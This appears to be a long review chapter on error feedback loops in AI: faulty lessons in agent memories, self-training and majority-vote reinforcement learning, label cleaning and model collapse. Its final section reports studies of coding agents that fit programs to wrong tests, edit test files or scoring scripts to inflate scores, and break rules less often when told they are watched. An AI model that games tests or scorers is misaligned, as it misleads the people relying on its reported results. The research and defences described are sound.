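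Zhu and colleagues tested how a trap affects later work, using customer-service tasks for which the agent's memory returned a lesson that people had confirmed to be a trap. They ran the tasks 60 times under each of three conditions. With the lesson in place, the agent repeated the error in 50% of runs and completed the task in 40%. Without the lesson, it repeated the error in 30% and completed the task in 55%. With a corrected version, it repeated the error in 20% and completed the task in 65%. Correcting the lesson thus worked better than deleting it, and the agent often made the same mistake even without the lesson. These were selected cases, so the figures do not show how much traps reduce success overall.

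Agents tend to follow wrong advice. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) gave five models plausible but wrong guidance for web tasks, and the models followed it at the first step in 63% to 72% of cases. The researchers supplied the guidance and used tasks on which memory was known to matter, so the rate may differ for lessons that agents write and retrieve in ordinary use.

### Separating the attempt, the lesson and the review

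Zhu and colleagues propose dividing the work among three models:

1. **Execute.** Two different models each attempt the task twice, without seeing each other's work.
2. **Distil.** A third model compares the four attempts, along with the task's rules and the feedback from its tools, and proposes lessons.
3. **Verify.** The two models that attempted the task vote separately on each lesson, and only lessons that both approve enter the memory.

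Three human reviewers, who did not know which method produced each lesson, then looked for traps in lessons from a set of retail customer-service tasks. They found traps in 22% of the lessons an agent drew from a single attempt of its own, 11% of those one model drew by comparing four of its own attempts, and 5% of those produced by the three-step method. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many lessons the reviewers examined, so it is hard to judge how much of the difference is due to chance.

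The lessons also helped on tasks that weren't used to create them. Across three customer-service domains, an agent completed 76.4% of new tasks without memory, 76.5% with lessons from a single attempt, 81.1% with lessons from comparing four attempts by one model, and 85.1% with lessons from the three-step method.

The next table shows how success on retail tasks changed as the team added parts of the method. The agents here retried the tasks that the lessons came from.

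| How the lessons were produced | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No lessons | 82.2% |
| One attempt, with lessons by the same agent | 82.9% |
| Four attempts by one model | 84.9% |
| Four attempts by different models | 85.9% |
| Separate model writes the lessons, no review | 87.1% |
| Full method with review | 88.6% |
| Full method, but one model in every role (best of three) | 87.1% |

Review added 1.5 points, while the earlier changes together added 4.2 points over lessons from a single attempt. Some rows in the table differ in more than one way, so it doesn't isolate the exact effect of each part. Adding a two-model review to lessons that one model had drawn from its own four attempts raised success only from 86.0% to 86.4%.

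The review removes many wrong lessons. In a test on a fixed set of proposals, 80% were right. Out of every 100 proposals, requiring both reviewers to approve would keep about 66 right lessons and 2 wrong ones, and reject 14 right and 18 wrong. The two reviewers separately missed 40% and 32% of the wrong lessons. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed about 13% of them; both actually missed 12%. Their mistakes were therefore close to independent in this test, the condition that made disagreements informative in the example of the 100 labels.

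Unlike the majority gate in the previous section, these reviewers could consult outside information, namely the rules of the task and the feedback from its tools. But they did not rerun the task to test a lesson, and the attempts they judged included their own. Zhu and colleagues warn that a reviewer may keep its original misconception and that different models may share errors.

### How a faulty rule comes back

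A wrong lesson that gets through can affect more than the next task. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang and colleagues describe a cycle they call error reproduction:

1. The agent infers a faulty rule from past attempts and stores it.
2. The rule influences how the agent carries out a later task.
3. The agent saves a record of that attempt.
4. The agent draws new rules from its saved attempts, and one of them contains the same error.

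Suppose the travel agent follows its advice to reorder the steps and retry. Its records now include several attempts to pay with a certificate, and it might infer from them that changing a reservation usually takes more than one payment attempt. Deleting the original advice would not remove this new rule or the records used to infer it.

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of the cycle in their agents' records. They flagged a rule if the agent succeeded at least five percentage points less often on tasks where it had retrieved the rule than on other tasks. In most of the six settings they examined, rules drawn from attempts where the agent had retrieved a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged than other rules. The largest gap was 55 percentage points.

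This pattern could come from error reproduction, but it could also come from task difficulty. An agent may retrieve some rules mainly on hard tasks, derive new rules from those tasks, and then retrieve the new rules on hard tasks too. Both the old and new rules would be flagged even if all of them were sound. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not establish a cause, and they do not report how many rules were in each group.

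### Discarding rules after use

They propose that the agent keep the raw attempts and their outcomes but not the rules. For each new task, the agent retrieves records of similar tasks and either uses them directly or writes temporary guidance from them, which it discards when the task ends. A selector chooses between these options based on how well each has worked on similar tasks, with a small penalty for the extra work of writing guidance.

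The team tested this on text-based household, shopping and science tasks with three language models. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. The team then froze its memory and tested it on new tasks.

| What the agent kept | Average success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Rules | 49.0% |
| Attempts and rules | 49.3% |
| Attempts | 53.5% |
| Attempts, with temporary guidance when useful | 59.9% |

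Stored rules were better than no memory on average, but adding them to the raw attempts lowered the score. The best design also had the selector, which could account for some of its lead. A closer test of discarding compared two versions that wrote guidance for the current task, only one of which stored it for later. Discarding the guidance was better in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28 percentage points. The gain could come from stopping errors or from fitting the guidance to each task.

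Discarding rules also gives up the benefit of good ones. On 30 tasks involving everyday apps, an agent succeeded 23% of the time without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect ones, though the difference between 23% and 20% is about one task. On the shopping tasks, having another language model review new rules raised the success rate with a rules-only memory from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the team permanently added the approved rules to the design that used temporary guidance, success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%.

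Raw records can also mislead an agent. Attempts made under faulty temporary guidance stay in the memory, so the agent can still repeat the errors. Liang and colleagues also gave agents the full transcript of the earlier chore instead of a note. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 then skipped the necessary check in 10% to 60% of runs, usually less often than with notes but far more often than without memory. Although the transcript preserved the original context, the agents still applied the user's permission too widely.

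### Why replacement allows a long-run average

Many memories replace old entries, which lets errors leave. The previous section's example, based on the analysis by Yang and colleagues, gave a wrong slot an 8% chance of becoming right at each update and a right slot a 2% chance of becoming wrong. The chance *p* that a slot is wrong then changes as follows:

next *p* = 0.92 × *p* + 0.02 × (1 − *p*)

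A memory that starts 90% wrong is 83% wrong after one update and 76.7% wrong after two, while one that starts with no errors goes to 2% and then 3.8%. Both error rates approach 20%, because each update closes a tenth of the remaining distance. Each update has an 8% chance of correcting a given error, so an error lasts 1/0.08 = 12.5 updates on average.

The starting point stops mattering because the memory has a fixed size and can always move between mostly right and mostly wrong. An append-only store only grows, so it can never return to an earlier state. The share of false entries in it may still settle, but at a level that depends on the early answers, as in the captured and recovering runs. Chen and colleagues, who studied the append-only case, point out that each result applies only to its own kind of store, and that deployed systems are closer to the kind that replaces entries.

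An agent that can replace any of its notes may still not recover from errors if it checks the notes only against each other. Suppose every slot in its memory holds an answer to the same two-answer question. The agent compares each slot with two others chosen at random, and changes it if both disagree. If 60% of the slots are wrong, a right slot becomes wrong with probability 0.6², or 36%, and a wrong one becomes right with probability 0.4², or 16%. After the agent has checked every slot once, about 65% are wrong. If 40% were wrong at the start, the share would fall to about 35%, so the memory moves towards whichever answer already has the majority.

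Yang and colleagues did not measure the two probabilities in their own system, which would require comparing runs with and without particular memories. They did test how well the system removes bad entries. It keeps up to four past attempts per task, such as the most efficient success and the latest failure. After the first round, they blanked out the useful part of 10% of the entries. After ten rounds, 0.15% of the entries were blank, compared with 1.02% in a memory that kept growing.

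Ten equal rounds of additions would reduce the share of blank entries from 10% to 1% even if none were removed, so the growing memory probably lost few of them. The result for replacement is encouraging, but a plausible wrong lesson may be harder to displace than a blank entry, which gives no advice. The benchmark also reported whether each task had succeeded, so the agent did not have to judge its own work.

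*Darwinian Memory* (2026) models a similar balance for agents that operate software through its graphical interface. A bad entry leaves the memory only if the agent reuses it, runs a check and recognises the error. More exploration only brings the memory to its long-run mix of good and bad entries sooner, while a better check would change that mix.

### What overwriting loses

Replacement can also remove correct entries. With the probabilities above, a correct entry lasts 50 updates on average before an error replaces it. If the agent overwrites its attempts as well as its lessons, it may also lose the evidence it needs to correct the error. For example, a travel agent that keeps only the advice to reorder its steps has no record that the system rejected the certificate.

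In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles that it could solve every time without memory. They gave the model correct solutions and had it rewrite its lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the drop came from repeatedly rewriting the lessons one puzzle at a time.

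Zhang and colleagues identify three causes, all of which can occur without a mistake in the original attempt. The model grouped puzzles that did not belong together, left out the conditions under which a lesson applied, and fitted its lessons too closely to a narrow run of examples.

Giving the agent control over its memory did not prevent the decline. In a longer test, coding agents could inspect, revise and delete their memories. With GPT-5.5, accuracy rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% by step 400. With Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 40% without memory to 58%, then fell to 48%. Two other models lost all their gains.

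One way to limit the damage is to edit lessons individually. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes a memory of short, separate items, each with a count of how often the agent has marked it helpful or harmful. An update changes only the relevant items and leaves the rest intact. The counts still depend on the agent's own judgement. Zhang and colleagues found mixed results for the method. On app tasks with one model, the success rate was 66% without memory, 73% with raw attempts and 65% with the method's lessons. The rate rose to 76% when the method had correct answers to learn from.

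Another option is to let the agent rewrite its rules freely while separate software keeps the evidence. In seven later runs of the grid games, Wu and colleagues gave agents a read-only log of every move and result. The agents wrote their rules as small programs and tested them against the log. After moving to a new level, they neither reused nor rewrote 74% of their earlier programs, and they could rebuild anything they needed from the log. They never removed old claims from their written notes, but used the log to settle contradictions.

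The log did not stop agents from applying a true observation too widely. The most damaging errors came from programs that contained a fixed value from one level that was wrong on the next. Agents fixed this by making the value an input they had to supply each time. The log also did not make weak agents strong, since the seven runs cleared between 34 and all 183 of the available levels. Agents never returned to a level they had cleared, so the experiment did not test whether they would later need what they had discarded.

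Keeping everything makes the logs hard to search. The largest reached 24.9 megabytes, and the agents had to write programs to search it. Zhang and colleagues expect agents with long histories to eventually need general lessons, because raw records grow without limit and are hard to apply to new problems.

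## Models trained on labels they produced or corrected

When a model trains on its own labels, any errors in them change its parameters, and deleting the labels afterwards does not reverse the change. Such errors are harder to undo than a wrong note, which an agent can't read again once it is deleted. Even so, training on self-produced labels often improves models, sometimes without any human labels.

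### Self-training and confirmation bias

Self-training lets a model learn from unlabelled data. *Semi-supervised learning for marine anomaly detection on board satellites* (2025) describes a simple version:

1. Train a model on items that people have labelled.
2. Use the model to predict a label for each unlabelled item.
3. Add the predictions whose probability exceeds a threshold to the training data, as if they were correct.
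4. Retrain the model on the human and machine labels together.

Suppose the human-labelled data include three pictures of huskies, two of them wrongly labelled as wolves. A model that learns these proportions gives any husky a 67% chance of being a wolf. If the confidence threshold for accepting the model's labels is 60% and there are 1,000 unlabelled husky pictures, the model labels them all as wolves. After retraining, 1,002 of the 1,003 husky pictures are labelled as wolves and the model's confidence is 99.9%, although nobody has added new evidence about huskies. A threshold of 70% would have kept these labels out, but no threshold stops an error that the model already makes with high confidence.

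Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, found that a model trained by naive self-training overfits to its own wrong labels, an effect known as confirmation bias. They reduced this bias by blending pairs of training images and requiring a minimum number of human-labelled items in each training batch. With these changes, self-training gave the best results of its time on several image datasets.

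### The majority answer as the label

A language model can also label questions by voting. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used this idea in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward:

1. The model answers a question 64 times.
2. The most common final answer becomes the label.
3. Each attempt earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise.
4. An update makes the rewarded attempts more likely, and the updated model casts the next votes.

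Zuo and colleagues trained models on test questions without showing them the answers. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students. Its average over three mathematics tests and one science test rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its science score fell slightly. The trained model's single answers were more accurate on average than the original model's majority votes, so training did more than teach the model to reproduce those votes.

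On AIME, the labels chosen by vote were initially right only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose ten attempts give the right answer once, one wrong answer twice, and seven other wrong answers once each. The vote selects the repeated wrong answer as the label. The seven other wrong answers still correctly receive zero, so 70% of the rewards are correct. But the remaining three rewards favour a wrong answer over the right one, so a high share of correct rewards does not fully explain why the method works.

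### When a wrong consensus takes hold

A majority vote among a model's attempts can be wrong by chance or because the model favours a wrong answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, show that adding votes reduces only the errors due to chance. If a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time, a vote of 11 attempts is right about 75% of the time and a vote of 101 about 98%. If the model picks the right answer only 40% of the time, these figures fall to about 25% and 2%. A large majority looks equally reliable whether its answer is right or wrong, so in general distinguishing the two cases requires outside information.

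Training then strengthens whichever answer is ahead. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that the probability of the initial majority answer approaches 100% if that answer stays in the majority and every update makes it more likely. Each of their idealised updates multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor. If each update doubled the odds, an answer that started with a 40% share would reach about 96% after five updates, whether or not it was right. Further training does not change a model that always gives this answer.

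In longer runs, a model can earn the full reward by ignoring the question. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) compared training on majority labels with training on true answers, using three sets of mathematics problems. On two sets, the best results were about equal. On the third, which had 17,398 problems, accuracy with majority labels peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward suddenly rose. The collapsed model gave nearly the same final answer to every problem.

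*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model answering science questions. The model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the speed of a wheel. All its attempts gave the same answer, so they earned the full reward.

He et al. trained a model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training remained stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. They suggest that a small set changes the model's answers to those problems without much affecting its general behaviour. In one run, almost all of the 32 majority answers used as labels were wrong, and the model still improved on other tests.

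Average accuracy can hide losses on individual problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked three models on each problem and classed 21.6% of problems overall as degraded and 0.7% as newly learned. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 53.8% degraded for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, compared with 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Llama's average accuracy on this set still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, because gains on other problems outweighed the losses.

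Lin and colleagues found an early warning sign that can be measured without true answers. The share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next fell before accuracy did, as the votes settled on wrong answers. They used this measure to reduce the weight of risky updates and to keep some reward for minority answers. Together with skipping some updates, these changes cut the share of degraded problems for Llama from 60.2% to 28.0%. The measure can't be used to tell which answer is right, because votes also settle when the model has found the correct one.

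### Why many wrong labels can do little harm

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for why training can tolerate so many wrong labels. Each update combines many questions, and a question's own label typically accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Errors on different questions mostly cancel if they push the model in unrelated directions, but they add up if they have a common pattern.

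To test this, they reversed some correct rewards and measured how closely the resulting update matched the direction of the update from true rewards. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated, and −1 means opposite. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1. For the last column of the table, they reversed the rewards of the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones.

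| Approximate share of rewards reversed | Reversed at random | Reversed by a rule about length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The value was 0.997 with majority labels, so the errors in those labels behaved like random errors. Training could also correct errors on problems it did not include. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 hard test problems, and after 20 training steps the majority answer was correct on 13 of them. Repeated sampling alone would have changed about a third as many.

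True labels still worked better. On MATH-500, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels and to 84.5% with true ones. The training experiments used one model and ran for only 20 steps, so they don't contradict the later collapses. Wilson and colleagues would expect self-made labels to fail when a model's errors share an obvious pattern, as they do when it answers 0 to everything.

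One remedy is to add evidence that does not come from the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check answers and gives verified ones more weight. It also reports that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder, so checks matter most on hard questions. *TRUER* (2026) warns that a checker trained on majority answers can inherit their errors, so the checker has to learn from something other than the votes.

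A model can sometimes check its own work if checking is much easier than solving. In a study by He and colleagues, models trained on puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target, and judged whether their own solutions were correct. Their judgements became less accurate at first, as training exploited weaknesses in them, but then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. For tasks that lack an easy check, Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of true answers to decide when to stop training.

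### Automated label cleaning

Unlike self-training, which labels unlabelled data, label cleaning changes existing labels. It can improve even models that had no part in the cleaning. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, cleaned data used to train search models. Each training example contains a query, one or more relevant passages, and other passages labelled irrelevant. People had usually read only a few passages per query, so some passages labelled irrelevant did answer the query.

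GPT-4o-mini, a cheap language model, first looked for passages wrongly labeled "irrelevant". GPT-4o, a stronger model, then rechecked every query with a suspect passage. In the largest dataset, it confirmed a problem in 326,301 of the 391,965 flagged queries. Only "irrelevant" labels could change, because people had chosen the relevant passages. The team also dropped queries with more than seven apparent errors, since those queries were probably ambiguous.

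They then trained new search models on different versions of the data. The table shows how well a small model called E5 ranks its first ten results, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Treatment of the suspect passages | Average on 16 test sets | Average on the 7 sets from sources outside the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Left as irrelevant | 0.508 | 0.425 |
| Whole training example removed | 0.506 | 0.423 |
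| Suspect passages removed | 0.511 | 0.431 |
| Relabelled as relevant | 0.515 | 0.445 |

Relabelling worked better than deletion, which suggests that the new labels added useful information. A larger model's score rose from 0.504 to 0.518. These gains are good evidence because people had built the test sets and the cleaning did not change them. Separately, on 670 random query-passage pairs, GPT-4o agreed with human judges considerably more than GPT-4o-mini did. On a test of claims about climate, however, E5's score fell from 0.391 to 0.367.

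Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, combined four language models, each with four prompts, to find wrong labels in four datasets. The labels record whether a text is consistent with its source. Two experts, both co-authors of the study, judged every disagreement between the models and the labels without seeing either answer, and found that 6% to 21% of the sampled labels were wrong. When the models were more than 95% confident, they were right in over two-thirds of their disagreements with the labels. Removing or reversing flagged labels in the training data improved later models by up to 4%. Because the experts checked only disagreements, any errors shared by the models and the original labels would remain.

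How well labels are cleaned depends on the model that cleans them. *ARHN* (2026), which also relabels search data, found that a smaller model changed an average of 3.1 passages per query from irrelevant to relevant, while a larger one changed 1.6. The smaller model probably made more mistakes, so a high number of corrections is not a sign of success. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) ranks methods on the assumption that every wrong label they find is then corrected, but acknowledges that real relabelling can add new errors.

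### Replacing or accumulating data

Models can also learn from text or images that earlier models generated in full. In that case, whether errors build up depends largely on what engineers do with the older data.

Suppose a model learns a single number, the average of its training data, and generates the next batch of data around that average. The first batch is real, and each batch has a random error with a typical size of 1. If each batch replaces the previous one, the errors add up:

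new error = old error + fresh error

After 100 batches, the typical error is √100, or 10. If engineers keep all the data instead, batch number *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the total:

new error = old error + fresh error / *i*

The variance of the error is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The typical error therefore stays below 1.3 however many batches there are. This bound assumes equally large and equally noisy batches whose fresh errors are independent and average zero.

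A consistent bias does not cancel out this way. The last column of the table shows the case where the model's output is always 1 above the average of its training data.

| Training data | Typical random error after 100 batches | Bias of the model after 100 batches |
|---|---|---|
| Latest generated batch only | 10 | 100 |
| First real batch and all generated batches | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| All batches, with half of each later batch real | 0.2 | 1.9 |

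In the second row, the bias keeps growing, though ever more slowly. In the third, it never exceeds 2.

Research on full models has found a similar contrast. Sengupta reports that Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that pure self-training causes "model collapse", in which rare cases vanish and the output becomes less varied. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) showed that the error stays bounded, however many rounds are run, if generated data are added to earlier data instead of replacing them.

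Researchers who disagree about how far collapse applies in practice mostly disagree about which of these situations real training resembles. The first row does not apply to a developer who keeps an archive of human text. But the archive may not be enough to prevent collapse if generated text has consistent biases and grows much faster than new human text. The theorems do not establish how fast either kind of text will grow.

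### Calibration as a limit on bias

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies the case where new human data keep arriving. In its example, some people tag their photos by hand and others accept a model's tags. Developers later train the next model on all the photos. Each round adds *m* items labelled by people and *k* labelled by the current model.

Their condition for stability is consistent calibration: on average, the bias of a model's labels differs from the bias of its training data by at most a small amount, *d*. This has to hold whatever labels the training data contain, as long as the mix of inputs stays the same. The bias added by the loop then never exceeds:

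*d* × (*m* + *k*) / *m*

Suppose the bias of the training data, measured relative to human labels, settles at *B*. The model's labels have a bias of at most *B* + *d*, and new human labels have none, so the average bias of a new batch is at most *k*(*B* + *d*)/(*m* + *k*). Setting this limit equal to *B* gives *B* = *kd*/*m*, and the model's bias of *B* + *d* then equals the bound.

If models supply 80% of new labels, the limit is 5*d*. At 99% it is 100*d*, which may be too high to offer much protection. The result also assumes that people keep labelling in the same way, the inputs do not change, and *d* does not grow with the dataset.

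Calibration depends on how the model chooses its labels. Suppose a set of photos shows health workers, two-thirds of them nurses and the rest doctors, with no visible clue to which is which. A model that always picks the likelier label tags everyone as a nurse, so the next dataset contains too many nurses. A model that picks labels at random in the learned proportions keeps the share at two-thirds, but it labels only 56% of the photos correctly, compared with 67% for the first model.

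Taori and Hashimoto found the same difference with GPT-2, an early language model. They counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average number per output rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model sampled its words, and from 2.5 to 5.7 when it searched for the most likely text. The second increase exceeded their predicted limit. That limit used an estimate of *d* from the first model and relied on a calibration guarantee that the search method lacked.

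In photos of activities where about 70% of the labels were female, the first image model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds in which 80% of the new labels were machine-generated, that rate rose to 97%. It still reached 95% when people supplied half the new labels.

Unlike calibrated sampling, later training on majority answers deliberately makes the most likely answer more common. This raises accuracy when the model tends to favour right answers, but reinforces errors when it doesn't. Calibration avoids that amplification but preserves errors already in the data. A calibrated model trained on the three husky pictures would still label two-thirds of huskies as wolves.

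### When relabelling helps

With two possible labels, a change fixes an error if the old label was wrong and creates one if it was right. Relabelling therefore reduces errors only if more than half of the changed labels were wrong. If two-thirds were wrong, as in the most confident disagreements that Nahum and colleagues checked, 100 changes would fix about 67 errors and create about 33. Overwriting the flagged CIFAR-10 labels from the first section would create more errors than it fixed, since most of those labels were right.

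The new errors also must not share a pattern that a model can learn. If all 33 were in sentences containing "not", the dataset would still have fewer errors overall, but a model trained on it might learn to misread such sentences. Wilson and colleagues' work suggests that 33 scattered errors would do much less harm.

The relabelling model's confidence cannot establish either condition. Someone with independent evidence can check a random sample of the changed labels and sort the mistakes by type. With a sample of 100, the estimated share of correct changes would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, small enough to distinguish two-thirds from half. Testing a newly trained model on human labels that the cleaning never touched would show whether the changes helped.

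## Coding agents that can change their tests or scoring code

A software test works much like a label. It compares a program's output for a given input with an expected value, which may be wrong. A scoring script combines many such comparisons into a single number. Both are reference data, and a coding agent can often edit them because they are in the same folders as the program it is working on.

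*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined over 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025 in 2,168 software projects. Coding agents added or changed test files in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% for other commits. Much of this test editing is probably routine maintenance, since new features need new tests and old tests become wrong when features change.

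Agents also write incorrect tests by accident. In a case from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer asked an agent for more thorough tests of a function that interprets years. The agent misunderstood the function and wrote a test that expected 1961 where the correct output was 1936. The test failed, which exposed the mistake. If the agent had changed the function to return 1961, the test would have passed and the mistake would have remained.

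*SWE Atlas* (2026) found that agents often write tests with checks so weak that the tests still pass when researchers deliberately break the code. One test by GPT-5.4 passed even after the researchers replaced a whole function with a line that always returned zero.

### What a full pass can hide

Suppose a program correctly returns 29 for the number of days in February 2000, but a test expects 28. The agent has at least three options.

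| What the agent does | Program afterwards | Test afterwards | All tests pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the test | Right | Right | Yes |
| Fits the program to the test | Wrong | Wrong | Yes |
| Reports the test and changes neither | Right | Wrong until someone fixes it | No |

If the program had the bug and the test was right, the agent could also get a full pass by changing the test to expect 28. A full pass can therefore result from correcting a wrong test, breaking a correct one, or making the program copy the test's error. Making the test read-only prevents the first two, but the agent can still fit the program to a wrong test.

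### Tasks that no correct program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses this kind of conflict to measure how often agents break their instructions. The researchers started with coding tasks that came with a written specification and a set of tests. They had a language model alter the tests in one of two ways:

- **One wrong value.** The altered test expects an output that contradicts the specification.
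- **Contradictory tests.** An added test expects a different result from an existing one, so a correct program cannot pass both.

The agents had instructions to put the specification first and not to modify the tests. An agent can pass only by breaking one of these instructions, so its pass rate is the rate at which it violates them.

The benchmark has 103 single-function puzzles and 349 repair tasks from real software projects, each with both kinds of alteration. For the repair tasks, the team ran the altered tests on a known good solution and on the unrepaired code, and kept an alteration only if both failed. They had no standard solutions for the puzzles, so they could not check the puzzle alterations this way.

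In October 2025, GPT-5 broke the rules on 76% of repair tasks with one wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9% of puzzles with one wrong value. On repair tasks with contradictory tests, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their violations, while OpenAI's models more often wrote code to fit the tests. Agents broke the rules more often on tasks that were easier in their original form, so difficulty alone does not explain the violations.

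A violation can improve the tests. In one published example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 changed a wrong test to expect the right behaviour and explained its reasoning in a comment. Under the obligation standard from the first section, this still counts as tampering, because the agent was clearly told not to change the tests. The violation rate therefore measures how often agents disobey, including when their edits are correct.

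### Hidden and read-only tests

Zhong and colleagues then restricted access to the tests on the repair tasks. Hiding the tests brought violations close to zero, and most of the few remaining passes came from programs general enough to accept unexpected tests. But agents also solved fewer of the unaltered tasks, perhaps because tests often contain details that a specification leaves open.

As a compromise, the team made the tests read-only by letting agents consult them but undoing any edits before scoring. Being able to see the tests restored the agents' performance on the original tasks. This approach worked well for models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that mostly edited tests, but agents could still write code to fit incorrect tests.

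The benefit of read-only tests therefore depends on the model. When Liang and colleagues ran the benchmark on newer Claude models, test edits made up only 11% of Claude Fable 5's violations, and 14% when the model had a memory of earlier, harmless sessions. Read-only tests would not have prevented most of its violations.

Making tests read-only can also reward the wrong program if some of the tests are faulty. Suppose 3 of 100 tests are wrong. A correct program passes 97, while a program fitted to every test passes all 100. Choosing by score would select the worse program. Self-improving systems that keep a fixed evaluator have the same problem.

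### Locking the scoring code

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) studied agents that try to improve a machine-learning model. Each agent's folder contained the training code, the test data and the script that calculated the model's score. An agent could raise the score by improving the model, but also by editing the scoring script or training the model on the test data. The three tasks were predicting credit risk, classifying small photographs and judging whether a text was positive or negative.

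The researchers compared four access regimes. In the two with a locked scorer, they calculated the score with a clean copy of the script stored outside the agent's folder. The agent could still edit its own copy, but those edits did not affect the score. In the two regimes that protected the test data, the training code could not read that data.

They first ran a scripted attack that tried both shortcuts, then ordinary agents whose instructions were simply to improve the score.

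| Access regime | Scripted edit of the scorer | Scripted use of test data | Ordinary runs with a compromised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing protected | Worked every time | Worked every time | Half |
| Scorer locked | Never worked | Worked every time | None |
| Test data protected | Worked every time | Never worked | Half |
| Both protected | Never worked | Never worked | None |

The ordinary agents never tried to train on the test data, but they edited the scorer in half their runs. Atinafu and Cohen counted any such edit as attempted tampering, whatever its purpose. When the edits could take effect, the reported scores tended to be well above the true ones.

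The figure of one half may reflect how one of the two types of agent was set up, not a general tendency. It combines both types, which made the same number of runs, and the paper does not report a separate rate for each. If one type always edited the scorer and the other never did, the combined rate would be exactly half. If each of the 240 runs in a group were a coin flip, an exactly even split would occur only about 5% of the time. The reported rate was 0.5 for both language models in the study, although rounding could hide a less even split.

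Both language models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and a version of Qwen1.5 (7 billion), were also small by current standards, so their behaviour is weak evidence about how often today's coding agents would edit a scorer. The result for the lock is more general, because editing a copy that isn't used for scoring cannot change the score. It assumes that the agent cannot reach the clean copy, and the study did not cover attempts to break out of the folder.

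Locking the scorer increased the ordinary agents' median running time by 25% to 31%. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, full protection added only about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the active agents' more frequent evaluations, each of which required extra checks.

### Recent agents that fit their code to the test

In *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), three newer Claude models attempted the single-function puzzles from ImpossibleBench. Each agent worked in an isolated environment where it could edit the visible tests. Software outside that environment recorded every command, and hidden tests that matched the specification checked the final program.

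Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120 (1.7%). All of these passes were on tasks with one wrong value, and Sonnet passed 43% of those. GPT-5's rate on similar puzzles a year earlier was 2.9%, but the two studies used different tools and instructions, so the difference does not show a trend.

In every violation, the agent had fitted its program to the wrong test. None of the final folders contained an edited test, so restoring the original files before scoring would not have prevented any of the violations. The outside record showed that Sonnet temporarily changed the test file in three runs, which the final files alone would not have shown.

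The agents usually fitted the code to the test early. Across 55 violations, including some from a later condition, the median was on the agent's fourth turn, and 16 came before the agent had run any test. A series of failed tests did not predict violations better than chance. Similarly, Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions raised the average violation rate on contradictory repair tasks only from 33% to 38%. Many agents seem to notice the conflict when they read the test and write code to pass it anyway.

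Ghosh then tried adding one sentence to Sonnet's instructions on the same 60 tasks.

| Added sentence | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full record | 8 of 60 |
| A person will review the work | 6 of 60 |
| The session is recorded | 6 of 60 |
| Do not fit the code to particular tests | 1 of 60 |

On the original, sound versions of 30 tasks, Sonnet passed 28 or 29 with each sentence and 29 without one. A repeat test of the recording notice gave a similar result, with 6 violations compared with 24 without it. The most effective sentence did not mention an observer, so the risk of being caught is not the only plausible explanation. These tests used one model and one wording of each sentence, so other models may respond differently.

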